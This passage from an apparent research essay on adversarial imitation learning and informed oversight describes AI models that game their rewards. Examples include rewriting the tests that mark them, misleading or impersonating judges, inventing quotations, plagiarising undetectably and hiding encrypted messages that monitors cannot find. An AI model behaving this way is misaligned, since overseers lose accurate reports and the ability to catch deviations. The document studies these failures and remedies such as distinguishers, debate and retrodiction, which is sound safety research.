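The features f might be speed and distance from the car ahead, and the weights w are unknown. The algorithm finds weights under which the expert outscores every policy the learner has tried so far. It then trains a new policy to score well under those weights, and repeats. Abbeel and Ng showed that after a few rounds the learner performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

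Christiano noticed that this algorithm is already a game against a distinguisher. A set of weights that scores the expert above every earlier policy is a rule for telling the expert apart from them, and the next policy is trained to pass as the expert under that rule. He called the correspondence "essentially perfect". On this reading, the algorithm imitates the expert, even though it is described in terms of rewards. It never outperforms the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that the features can measure.

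Taylor and colleagues doubted that inverse reinforcement learning would scale safely, because it assumes that people act to maximise some reward, when they are often irrational and ill-informed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extract a person's goals and hand them to a more powerful system. It matters less if the reward is used only to test how closely the learner resembles a person, although the learner will then copy irrational behaviour too.

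The early algorithms needed a lot of computation because they had to train a learner to completion every time the reward changed (Barde, Roy and colleagues, *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, 2020). In 2016, Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, avoided this by using the alternating updates of Goodfellow and colleagues. GAIL compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs for the expert and for the learner. It reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions and gives the learner a bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

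The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents GAIL as an answer to the mismatch between training on situations the expert encountered and acting in situations the learner itself creates. Because of this mismatch, one odd word in an imitation of Ruth can lead to another. In adversarial training, the learner practises on sequences it produced itself, and the distinguisher scores them lower when they drift from how Ruth writes. Ruth's old answers are enough for this, without her demonstrating what she would have written next, provided the distinguisher can generalise from them.

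Barde and colleagues then removed the reinforcement learning as well. They built the distinguisher out of two policies, the current imitator q and an adjustable one r, with D = r/(r + q). The best D is p/(p + q), where p is the expert's policy, so training the distinguisher drives r towards p, and r then becomes the next imitator. The method did about as well as established ones on a range of control tasks. It requires calculating the probability of a whole sequence, which hidden reasoning makes impractical.

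### From text generators to reasoning models

Early attempts to apply this method to text were disappointing. SeqGAN, published in 2017, was the first to use the distinguisher's output as a reward for generating text, but its updates were very noisy. According to later criticism summarised in *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021), many adversarial systems had appeared to beat ordinary supervised learning because researchers tested the supervised models at an unfavourable *temperature*, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. When researchers varied the temperature, the supervised models usually produced better text at the same level of variety.

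Wu and colleagues suspected that earlier distinguishers had been too weak to give useful rewards, so they used pretrained language models for both the imitator and the distinguisher. Their distinguisher also saw the human text and the generated text side by side. They collected 500 human judgements on each of four tasks. When the system had to write a sentence from given words, judges preferred the adversarial model to the supervised one by 59.6 to 34.6 per cent, and when it had to finish a story, by 60.5 to 23.4 per cent. The other two tasks had no prompt, and there the difference was not significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that without context even people find it hard to tell whether a text is real, so the distinguisher has little evidence to judge by.

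More recent work treats a large model's whole answer as one action. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses SPIN, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model on an expert's answers by comparing them with answers sampled from the model itself. Viewed as adversarial imitation, one step chooses the reward function that gives the largest gap between the expert's average reward and the model's, and the other changes the model to close that gap.

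Cai and colleagues applied the game to reasoning models with RARO, a method in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then gives an answer. The critic receives that answer and the expert's without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so picking an answer had the higher expected reward only when the pick was more than 55 per cent likely to be correct. The policy received 1 if the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

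| | Supervised learning | RARO | Reinforcement with a true checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters (% correct) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters (% correct) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, 7 billion parameters (% preferred to the human's poem) | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

In Countdown, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, RARO learns only from examples but does nearly as well as training with a program that checks each answer. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, the gap is wider. Neither task tests imitation of people, because the Countdown examples came from GPT-5, and in mathematics matching the expert's answer is much the same as being right.

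The poems are closer to the original purpose, because the examples were about 40,000 human poems. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem a quarter of the time. This figure measures quality more than resemblance, because a perfect imitator would win half the time, but so would a poet who wrote as well as the humans in a completely different style.

RARO's critic compares answers without access to the reasoning behind them. In one Countdown example, the model tried nineteen combinations, noting "too high" or "too low", before it found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). Nobody had demonstrated such a search. Searching this way is useful for solving problems, but the training pushes only the model's final answers to be human-like.

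### Combining the distinguisher with a test of correctness

RARO is for tasks that no program can check. Damani and colleagues asked whether a distinguisher could help where a check exists but leaves out much of what people want. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two signals, so a repaired program has to pass its tests and also look like a human's repair:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y), x).

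Here φ(y) is a description of the answer and the distinguisher's only input. An answer that fails the check gets zero reward, however human it looks. This formula works with plain D but not with the log ratio, which averages below zero for any imperfect imitator. With the log ratio, a correct answer would on average get less reward than a wrong one, giving the model an incentive to fail the check.

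Training on the tests alone led to wholesale rewrites of the faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as training on the tests alone did, but kept its edits about as small as the human ones.

For stories, the human examples were 25,000 highly rated replies to writing prompts on Reddit, and the "check" was whether an AI judge preferred the model's story to the human's. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones, and about 30 per cent were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human range because a distinguisher can easily detect such habits.

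The third task tested *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the check. The model had to solve a Countdown puzzle and return two files, its solution and the test that would mark it, so it could pass by rewriting the test. Models rewarded only for passing learned to rewrite the test almost every time, and the rate stayed above 96 per cent even when Damani and colleagues penalised them for moving away from their supervised starting model. Models trained with VARL rewrote the test about 1 per cent of the time, and their true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

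The formula for the best distinguisher helps to explain this. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and 10 per cent of them cheated. Suppose that 90 per cent of the passing answers from the model being trained cheat. The best distinguisher then gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90) = 0.10 and an honest one 0.90, so an honest answer gets nine times the reward. In the experiment, cheating spread around the thirtieth training step and then fell back to almost nothing.

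By the same formula, honesty loses its advantage once the model cheats as often as the examples do, in 10 per cent of answers. Below that rate, the best distinguisher would favour cheating. A perfect imitator would have cheated as often as the examples, so imitation doesn't explain why VARL cheated less. One likely reason is that the distinguisher continued to train on stored answers from earlier in the run, including the cheating ones. Damani and colleagues warn that the method will not always prevent reward hacking, and there is no reason to expect it to when the examples come from people who cheat often.

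### When one side gets ahead

Both learners change throughout training, and the game works only if they change at compatible speeds. Early in training, the imitator's answers are so bad that the distinguisher rejects them all with near certainty, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that the imitator then learns almost nothing. The imitator is supposed to reduce log(1 − D), where D is the probability the distinguisher assigns to an answer being human. When D is 0.001, a small improvement in the answer barely changes log(1 − D). Goodfellow and colleagues trained the imitator to increase log D instead, which is about a thousand times as sensitive to D at that value and leads to the same end point.

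The problem takes another form in text generators. If eight answers all score close to zero, none stands out for the program to reinforce. To address this, Damani and colleagues updated the distinguisher only when its accuracy on the latest answers fell below 80 per cent.

An imitator that gets ahead of its distinguisher causes a different problem. For example, the distinguisher for the narrow imitator of Ruth rates a note at 0.97. If that distinguisher stayed fixed, the imitator would do best by recommending a note every time. The distinguisher would eventually learn that notes are suspicious, and the imitator would switch to something else. Christiano warned that a distinguisher trained only against the current imitator could repeat this cycle forever and lose each time. He recommended training it against all the strategies that had appeared so far.

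RARO's experiments support his claim. Half of the critic's training pairs came from a store of past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, the critic's reward swung wildly after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every pair a tie. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent. Even with the store, rewards oscillated on the poems. Cai and colleagues could not say how much of this was due to instability and how much to there being many good ways to write a poem.

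Adversarial training also has a reputation for losing variety. In what Goodfellow and colleagues call "the Helvetica scenario", an imitator trained too long against an outdated distinguisher gives nearly the same output whatever it starts from. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) attributes the problem to the objective, arguing that the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves in practice like KL(q‖p), which penalises missing answers only lightly. In the example of Ruth, the narrow imitator scores slightly worse than the wide one, which gives this explanation only weak support. The stories also point the other way. VARL's were more varied than those of the model trained on the judge alone, because a distinguisher that keeps up with the imitator can penalise whatever occurs too often. The relative speed of the two learners seems to matter at least as much as the choice of divergence.

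### A distinguisher that knows grammar but not content

Even when training is stable, the imitator can learn the wrong thing. Taylor and colleagues describe a distinguisher that can judge grammar but not content. It gives every grammatical answer the same score, so the imitator learns only to write grammatically. Asked about the furniture company, such an imitator could recommend advertising the sofas as fireproof as often as it recommends renegotiating the lease, and the distinguisher could only guess whether a human wrote the answer.

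The Sudoku test fails in the same way. If the distinguisher checks only that every square contains a digit, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent as soon as the imitator fills in the grid, even if the imitator never solves a puzzle. Fifty per cent therefore means only that this particular distinguisher found no difference. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes the point mathematically. Unless the distinguisher is the best possible one, the imitator is reducing only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the bound can fall while the divergence does not.

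Something close to this happened in the Python experiment, where Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the distinguisher's verdict as the only reward, leaving out the tests. The model learned to make small edits like a human's, but its repairs worked no more often than before. The human repairs were correct, so a distinguisher that could recognise correctness would have rewarded correct repairs. This one evidently relied on the size and look of the edit. Having the distinguisher reason first seems to help, at least in mathematics, where RARO's critic labelled every comparison a tie when it had to answer without reasoning.

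Giving a distinguisher more detail doesn't necessarily make it better. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on length, and the imitator's stories grew and shrank in response. They got better results with short summaries of plot, style and tone, but the game then doesn't control anything the summaries leave out. If the summaries omit, say, whether a story defames a real person, the imitator loses no reward however often it defames people.

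The operators also cannot easily find out what standards a distinguisher applies. RARO's critic writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of standards from them, and the critic might prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

One question from the MIRI talk is whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so, by how much. RARO uses the same model for both, so they are equally capable, and that was enough to improve the model's mathematics and poems. It is much less clear whether equal capability would be enough against an imitator that tries to hide its deviations from human behavior, because even a distinguisher far more capable than the imitator misses some deviations.

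## How an imitator can learn answers that only look right

An imitator whose distinguisher judges only grammar learns nothing about content, because answers that look alike to the distinguisher earn the same reward. A *hidden deviation* is any difference between the imitator's answers and the human's that the distinguisher, or a person overseeing the training, cannot detect. (Imitators also invent facts when they lack knowledge the human had, which is a separate fault.)

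Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to write original novels from a collection of human ones. The system could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A reader comparing the two books would notice immediately, but would first have to find the original. The copy also reads like human writing, because a human wrote the original. A distinguisher that judges only the prose would therefore score it highly, even if the novelist the system is supposed to imitate has never plagiarised anything.

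In their other example, a system produces pictures of cats. The faintest variations in shade in a digital picture look like random noise, and the system could replace them with an encrypted message to a third party. Nobody without the key could tell the message from noise. Arbital gives this as the drawback of adversarial training.

The formula for the best possible distinguisher offers no protection here. Suppose the faint shading in a human's picture amounts to 1,000 random bits, so that all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns are equally likely, and the imitator's code uses only 2³⁰⁰ of them. For a picture from the imitator, the best distinguisher computes

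D* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰) ≈ 2⁻⁷⁰⁰,

which is practically zero, so it would catch the imitator every time. KL(q‖p) is 700 · log 2, or about 485, whereas none of the imperfect imitators of Ruth reached 1. But to compute D*, the distinguisher would have to know which patterns the code uses, and good encryption makes that infeasible without the key. Any distinguisher that engineers could actually run would stay at 0.5, and the imitator would earn as much as a perfect one. Retrodiction was supposed to avoid this, because such an imitator gives nearly all of the human's real pictures a probability of zero.

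The two examples differ in why a system would deviate. Copying a good novel is easier than writing one, so a system that has to produce good novels could learn to plagiarise by trial and error. An imitation reward neither encourages nor discourages sending messages, so they would need some other cause, such as a second reward or a goal the system had acquired on its own.

### Why a cleverer judge may still miss it

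A system can plagiarise a novel by copying one book, but a judge who wants to rule out plagiarism has to compare the novel with every book the system could have copied. If the library holds a million books and the judge can check a thousand of them for each new novel, the judge catches one copy in a thousand. A judge ten times as fast catches one in a hundred. A more intelligent judge does better, but the judge has to be far more intelligent than the plagiarist. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the general point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

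An example in Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows that an overseer can fail to judge a learner's work even when it is better than the learner at the task. The learner solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and shows the overseer only part of its grid. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that can be completed correctly. It can solve the Sudoku too, but most of its solutions differ from the learner's, so a mismatch doesn't show that the learner's partial grid is wrong.

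### The informed oversight problem

Researchers call the general difficulty the *informed oversight* problem. A learner receives a question x and gives an answer y, whose true value U(x, y) the overseer cannot observe directly. The overseer gives a reward B(x, y), its estimate of that value, and training pushes the learner towards the answer with the highest B. For an imitator, U measures how closely the answer follows the human's behaviour, and B is the distinguisher's output.

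Maximising B amounts to maximising U when the learner cannot predict the overseer's errors. In symbols, the condition is

E[B(x, y) − U(x, y) | what the learner knows] = 0 for every answer y.

The overseer may still make mistakes. A tired reader who adds or removes two points at random does no lasting harm, because the learner can't exploit errors it can't foresee, but one who gives every undetected copy two points too many does a lot. Arbital explains that a smarter overseer doesn't guarantee the condition, since the learner may have had thoughts on the way to its answer that the overseer never had.

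"What the learner knows" has to include whatever the learner can discover by trial and error. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview by Filan, the researcher Scott Emmons counts behaviour as deceptive if training arrives at it and it earns better ratings by giving people worse beliefs. His definition doesn't refer to what goes on inside the system, so it applies whether or not the system has any model of those people.

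Emmons and four co-authors also proved what happens when the condition fails. Let y* be the best answer and ŷ the one with the highest reward. If ŷ is worse than y*, then U(ŷ) < U(y*) but B(ŷ) ≥ B(y*), so B − U must be larger for ŷ. This can happen in only two ways. Either the overseer overrates ŷ by more than it overrates y*, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or it underrates ŷ by less than it underrates y*, with some loss of true value, which they call *overjustification*. Emmons illustrates both with a child whose parents want the house clean. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch (deceptive inflation), or really clean but keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, which wastes time and interrupts their television (overjustification).

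### Showing the overseer more

The most direct remedy is to show the overseer the learner's internal workings. A judge who watched the system open a particular novel and reword it would not need to search the library. If the overseer can use all the information the learner has, the learner cannot use private knowledge to predict the overseer's errors. Arbital objects that the overseer must then understand those workings, and a remedy that depended less on this would be preferable. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2016 for making neural networks easier to inspect and found that none addressed a system capable of manipulating its supervisors.

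An alternative is to leave the overseer misinformed and correct the ratings afterwards. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rated it highly when the hand was only in front of the ball. Anyone who knew that these raters believed the hand was grasping the ball could infer that they valued grasping, and reward that instead.

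The method works like a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose Ruth rates business plans, and her rating is the sum of a value for honest figures and a value for profit. She gives 4 to a plan she believes is honest but unprofitable, and 10 to one she believes is both honest and profitable, so honesty is worth 4 to her and profit 6. If the second plan is actually neither, its true value to her is 0. But if every plan had looked both honest and profitable to her, we could learn only the total of 10 from her ratings, and a plan with just one of the two qualities could be worth almost anything. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of qualities that can occur. The method still requires someone to know both what Ruth believed and what the plan is really like, and a person who knew what the plan is really like could often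 rate it directly. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models could approximate the raters' beliefs, but they have not yet tested this.

### Asking for justifications

The overseer can also require the learner to justify its answer. This solves the Sudoku problem, because the learner can hand over the rest of the grid, but it doesn't solve the problem of the cat pictures. As a comment on Arbital's page points out, the decoded message is a short proof that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer could require the learner to generate the faint shading by a provably random method, but that fix is specific to hidden messages. In most realistic cases there are arguments on both sides, and the overseer has to get the learner to produce the arguments against its own answer.

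Christiano suggested training the system to output a report along with its action. If the system writes a novel, the report might list the works the novel borrows from. Taylor and colleagues could not say what form the report should take in general. A report designed to reveal plagiarism and hidden messages would not cover a third kind of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of.

Even if the form is right, the incentives may not favor original work. Suppose the overseer gives an original novel 8, an undetected copy 10 and a confessed copy 2, plus a bonus for an informative report. With a bonus of 5, a confessed copy earns 7, so the learner does best to copy without confessing. With a bonus of 9, a confessed copy earns 11, so the learner does best to copy and confess. No bonus makes an original novel the best choice, because the learner has little to confess about it.

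Saunders proposes a solution in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The overseer rates each novel before reading its report, but remembers all earlier reports and gives the bonus only for new information. The first time the learner copies a novel and confesses, it scores 10 + 9 = 19. The next time, the overseer recognises the trick and gives the copy 2 with no bonus, so the original novel scores higher, with 8. Each novel is a separate training episode, so the learner has no reason to write badly now so that it has something to confess later.

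Rewarding the learner for confessing its tricks works only if each confession teaches the overseer to recognise a whole class of them. If a confession exposes only one copied book, the learner can copy another. Saunders also notes that a reward available only once for each kind of explanation gives the learner very little to learn from. And a system may become able to deceive before it can explain how, in which case nobody can detect the deception in the meantime.

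The imitator and the human can both write justifications for their answers, so the distinguisher can compare their reasons as well as their answers. This should make strange answers easier to spot. But training then rewards the imitator for giving reasons that look like the human's, and it could learn to do so regardless of how it reached its answer.

### Improbable oversight

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders accepts that the overseer will nearly always miss the offence and compensates with a larger penalty. The overseer needs only a method that detects the offence with a probability above zero. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is.

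Take the judge who checks a random thousand books out of a million, and suppose copying earns the learner 1 more than writing an original novel. With a penalty P for a detected copy, the average gain from copying is

1 − P/1,000,

which is negative only if P is above 1,000. At P = 2,000, the learner loses 1 on average each time it copies. A system that knows the rules and can do this calculation would never plagiarise, so the overseer would never have to catch it.

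A system that learns only from rewards it has received is penalised about once in every thousand copies. It has a 37 per cent chance of getting through its first thousand copies unpunished (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and each of those copies makes it copy more often. Its average reward from copying is also very noisy. After 4,000 copies, the standard error is still about 1, as large as the average loss from copying. Common training practice makes this worse. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, clips extreme rewards from its distinguisher to keep training stable. If developers clipped the penalty at 10, copying would gain 0.99 on average, so the penalty would no longer deter it.

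Developers could avoid the wait by showing the learner prepared examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached. But penalties for known offences may not teach the learner about new kinds. A learner that has seen penalties for copied chapters may not infer that translating an obscure foreign novel is also forbidden, and the offences that overseers most need to prevent are the ones they haven't thought of. To address this, developers could let the learner ask during training whether a particular action would count as an offence, so that it could learn about penalties without incurring them. But the learner would have to plan around its future reward and see the value of asking, and planning around reward is what made outcome-directed agents worrying.

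Saunders found further problems when the learner is unsure whether it is committing an offence. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it is likely to resemble one by accident. It also gains by making any resemblance harder to find. With a fixed penalty of 2,000, lowering the chance of detection from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the average penalty from 2 to 0.2. Saunders corrects this by setting the penalty according to the chance of detecting the particular offence, so that it rises to 20,000 in the second case and the average stays at 2. The overseer rarely knows that chance. Deliberately underestimating it keeps the deterrent, but also keeps some of the excessive caution.

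False alarms also weaken the incentive to write honestly. If the judge wrongly accused one honest novelist in 2,000, a penalty of 2,000 would lower the average reward for honest writing by 1, removing much of its advantage. The scheme seems most useful where proof of an offence is rare but unmistakable, as with two nearly identical books.

### What happens when judges reward approval

Experiments with fallible judges mostly reward the learner for winning approval rather than for imitation, but they show how far it can exploit a judge's errors. According to Lang and Forré's summary, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models misled people who had limited time or competence to judge their answers and programs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received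 the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). This is evidence that the model's language got worse, but it doesn't establish how many more answers were wrong.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and then trained on its own preferences. Zhou checked the answers against a key that neither the model nor the judge saw. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, acceptance hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points,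 so the judge's reward was responsible for the rise in acceptance.

Other judges fell for the same wrong answers, although the learner had never trained against them. These figures come from the most conservative of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the learner's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57 | 77 |
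| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, only if all three accept | 44 | 55 |

Training directly against the unanimous verdict of the three judges made the problem worse. They then accepted 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not used in training, accepted 85 per cent. Zhou suggests that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible makes every judge more likely to accept it.

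The accuracy of 20 per cent is artificially low, because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. This matters, because the room for exploitation depends on how often the learner is wrong. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a.

The gap can be at most 79 points when accuracy is 21 per cent, and it reached about 74. When the model could reason, it started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 9 points. Judges are therefore least reliable on tasks at the edge of the learner's ability, where developers most need them.

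Zhou also found an effective remedy for these problems. Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself did little, and it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2 per cent, even when it could see the learner's answer. The judge must be able to solve the problem, and the remedy made a weak judge of computer programs slightly worse. The remedy also needs questions with one right answer. In Arbital's partial Sudoku, the overseer's solution would usually differ from the learner's even if the learner's was good, and the same is true of novels and advice.

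Another approach shows the judge arguments against an answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one arm, the judge read only the model's solution. In the other, the same model also acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

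Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined while its reward kept rising. Among other things, it learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training with a program that checked the answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate with a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the program. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

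But the critic can exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at length and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think players in a debate will hack the judge by default unless developers restrain them. Instructions did little to prevent this. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up as argumentative as one told to attack, because both were rewarded for winning. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solver. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

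Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to persuade the fixed judge of the correct verdict, with rewards based on the answer key. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately in a separate test. Recognising that a solution is wrong and convincing a weaker judge of this are apparently different skills.

A stronger judge may only hide the failure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the trained models' scores from them rose while those from the large model fell, which revealed the problem. When the small judges reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too, but inspection showed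 that the trained models had learned a deceptive formula that earned high scores from both. The formula worked even though the large model's instructions already included a rule against such tricks. One of these trained models, with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

### What is different when the reward is for imitation

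A distinguisher has an advantage over all these judges because it always gets feedback on which of its verdicts were wrong. The training program can provide this feedback because it records who wrote each answer, whereas an approval judge without an answer key never receives it. If the imitator adopts a trick that humans don't use, the distinguisher keeps receiving correctly labelled examples of it. The distinguisher can then learn to penalise the trick, provided it shows up in the text the distinguisher reads and is simple enough to recognise. The judges of Kenton and Liu were fixed, so they could not learn in this way.

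Developers have begun to use distinguishers against reward hacking. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses one to train a system that generates chords while a person plays. The system earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the distinguisher's score for how closely the chords resemble those in the training data. The distinguisher keeps training on the system's latest output. Damani and colleagues used a distinguisher to suppress cheating on programming tests. They trained it only on answers that had passed the tests, so it could not rely on obvious failures and had to learn how the model's passing answers differed from human ones.

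The advantage disappears if the distinguisher learns too slowly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that updating the distinguisher only once per policy update produces a noisy reward that is open to hacking. One of its remedies is to update the distinguisher several times per policy update. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a learner and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors, and preventing this requires an outside source of human preferences or real competition. Human answers provide an outside source, but only for qualities that the distinguisher can detect in them.

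The successes are therefore weak evidence about hidden deviations, since the researchers knew what kind of cheating to look for and the distinguisher could detect it. Damani and colleagues' experiment on Python repairs, which trained the model on the distinguisher's verdict alone, is more informative. Training didn't change the qualities that the distinguisher couldn't detect, whereas Kenton's solver became less accurate as it learned to get higher scores from its judge. One experiment on small repairs can't establish that imitation rewards generally do less damage than rewards from a judge. It would help to repeat the experiment with a quality that the model already has but could get more reward by abandoning, such as originality in novels, and to measure how much of it remains after training.

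## Scoring the imitator by the probability of the human's real answer

A distinguisher has to find what is wrong with the imitator's answers. Retrodiction avoids this search by testing the imitator only on answers the human really gave. Arbital explains that the name comes from the requirement that it be possible to show, in hindsight, that the human's answer had a high probability. When the human is Ruth, the imitator commits to a distribution q(y|x) over the possible answers, the training program reveals her real answer y*, and the imitator earns the log score, log q(y*|x). Once the imitator is in use, a separate program draws the imitator's answers at random from q.

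The log score is proper, so an imitator can't raise its expected score by misstating its probabilities. If Ruth is divided 60 to 40 between the lease and the sofas, an honest forecast averages −0.67. A forecast of 90 to 10 averages 0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.1 = −0.98, because the heavy loss whenever she mentions the sofas outweighs the gain on the lease. The general proof takes one line. Since log t is never more than t − 1, any stated q and true p satisfy

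Σ p log q − Σ p log p = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the answers the human can give. The two sides are equal only if q = p.

### What a hidden message costs

In the cat-picture example, a system hid an encrypted message in the faint shading of its pictures, and no distinguisher could find the message without the key. Retrodiction can penalize the message without the key, because the score depends only on the probability of the human's pictures. To send a message of m bits, the system has to use only shading patterns that decode to that message, on average one pattern in every 2ᵐ. Even a one-bit message rules out half the patterns. The human's pictures contain all the patterns equally often, so half of those pictures would have a probability of zero and score minus infinity. The message earns the system no reward to offset this, because the score doesn't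 depend on what the system's own pictures contain.

Arbital lists "No steganography problem" as the advantage of retrodiction. Steganography means hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. Arbital gives no argument for this advantage, and the argument above holds only if a separate program makes the random draw. An imitator that chose its own random numbers could state the right probabilities during training and still pick a coded pattern when it produced a picture. Language models normally meet this condition, because ordinary software outside the network draws each word.

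### Adding up hidden reasoning

If the imitator reasons before it answers, the program has to add up the probability of Ruth's answer over every line of reasoning z that could lead to it:

q(y|x) = Σ q(z|x) · q(y|x, z).

Suppose Ruth's real answer was to renegotiate the lease, and the imitator has two possible lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.5. If it starts from the rent, it recommends renegotiating with probability 0.8. If it starts from the losses on sofas, that probability is 0.02. The real answer has total probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41, so the imitator scores log 0.41, or about −0.89.

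In a real system, the full sum can't be computed, but one could estimate it by running the imitator many times and averaging q(y|x, z) over the reasoning it produces. However, if only one line of reasoning in a million leads to Ruth's answer, a thousand runs will probably miss it, and the estimate will be close to zero no matter how good the imitator is.

*Importance sampling* looks for the relevant reasoning on purpose. A second system, the guide, sees Ruth's answer and proposes lines of reasoning that could have led to it. Let g(z|x, y) be the probability that the guide proposes z. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by g gives

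q(y|x) = Σ g(z|x, y) · w(z), where w(z) = q(z|x) · q(y|x, z) / g(z|x, y).

This is the average of the weight w over the guide's proposals, so the program can estimate it by drawing some proposals, computing w for each and taking the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any guide that has some chance of proposing each line of reasoning that could produce the answer. If the guide can never propose some of those lines, the estimate is too low on average.

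The guide is given the answer, so it could propose the reasoning "the answer is to renegotiate the lease", after which the imitator would give Ruth's answer with probability close to 1. The weight w prevents this from inflating the score. It contains q(z|x), the probability that the imitator would have written that sentence without seeing the answer. If that probability is tiny and the guide proposes the sentence often, w is tiny too.

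### The variational lower bound

Training needs the logarithm of the average weight, and a few noisy samples estimate that badly. The average of the logarithms is much easier to work with. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average:

log q(y|x) ≥ Σ g(z|x, y) · log w(z).

The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*. In the example, its value depends heavily on how well the guide infers which reasoning produced the answer.

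| Guide's split between rent and sofas | Weight for rent | Weight for sofas | Average weight | Average log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −2.07 |
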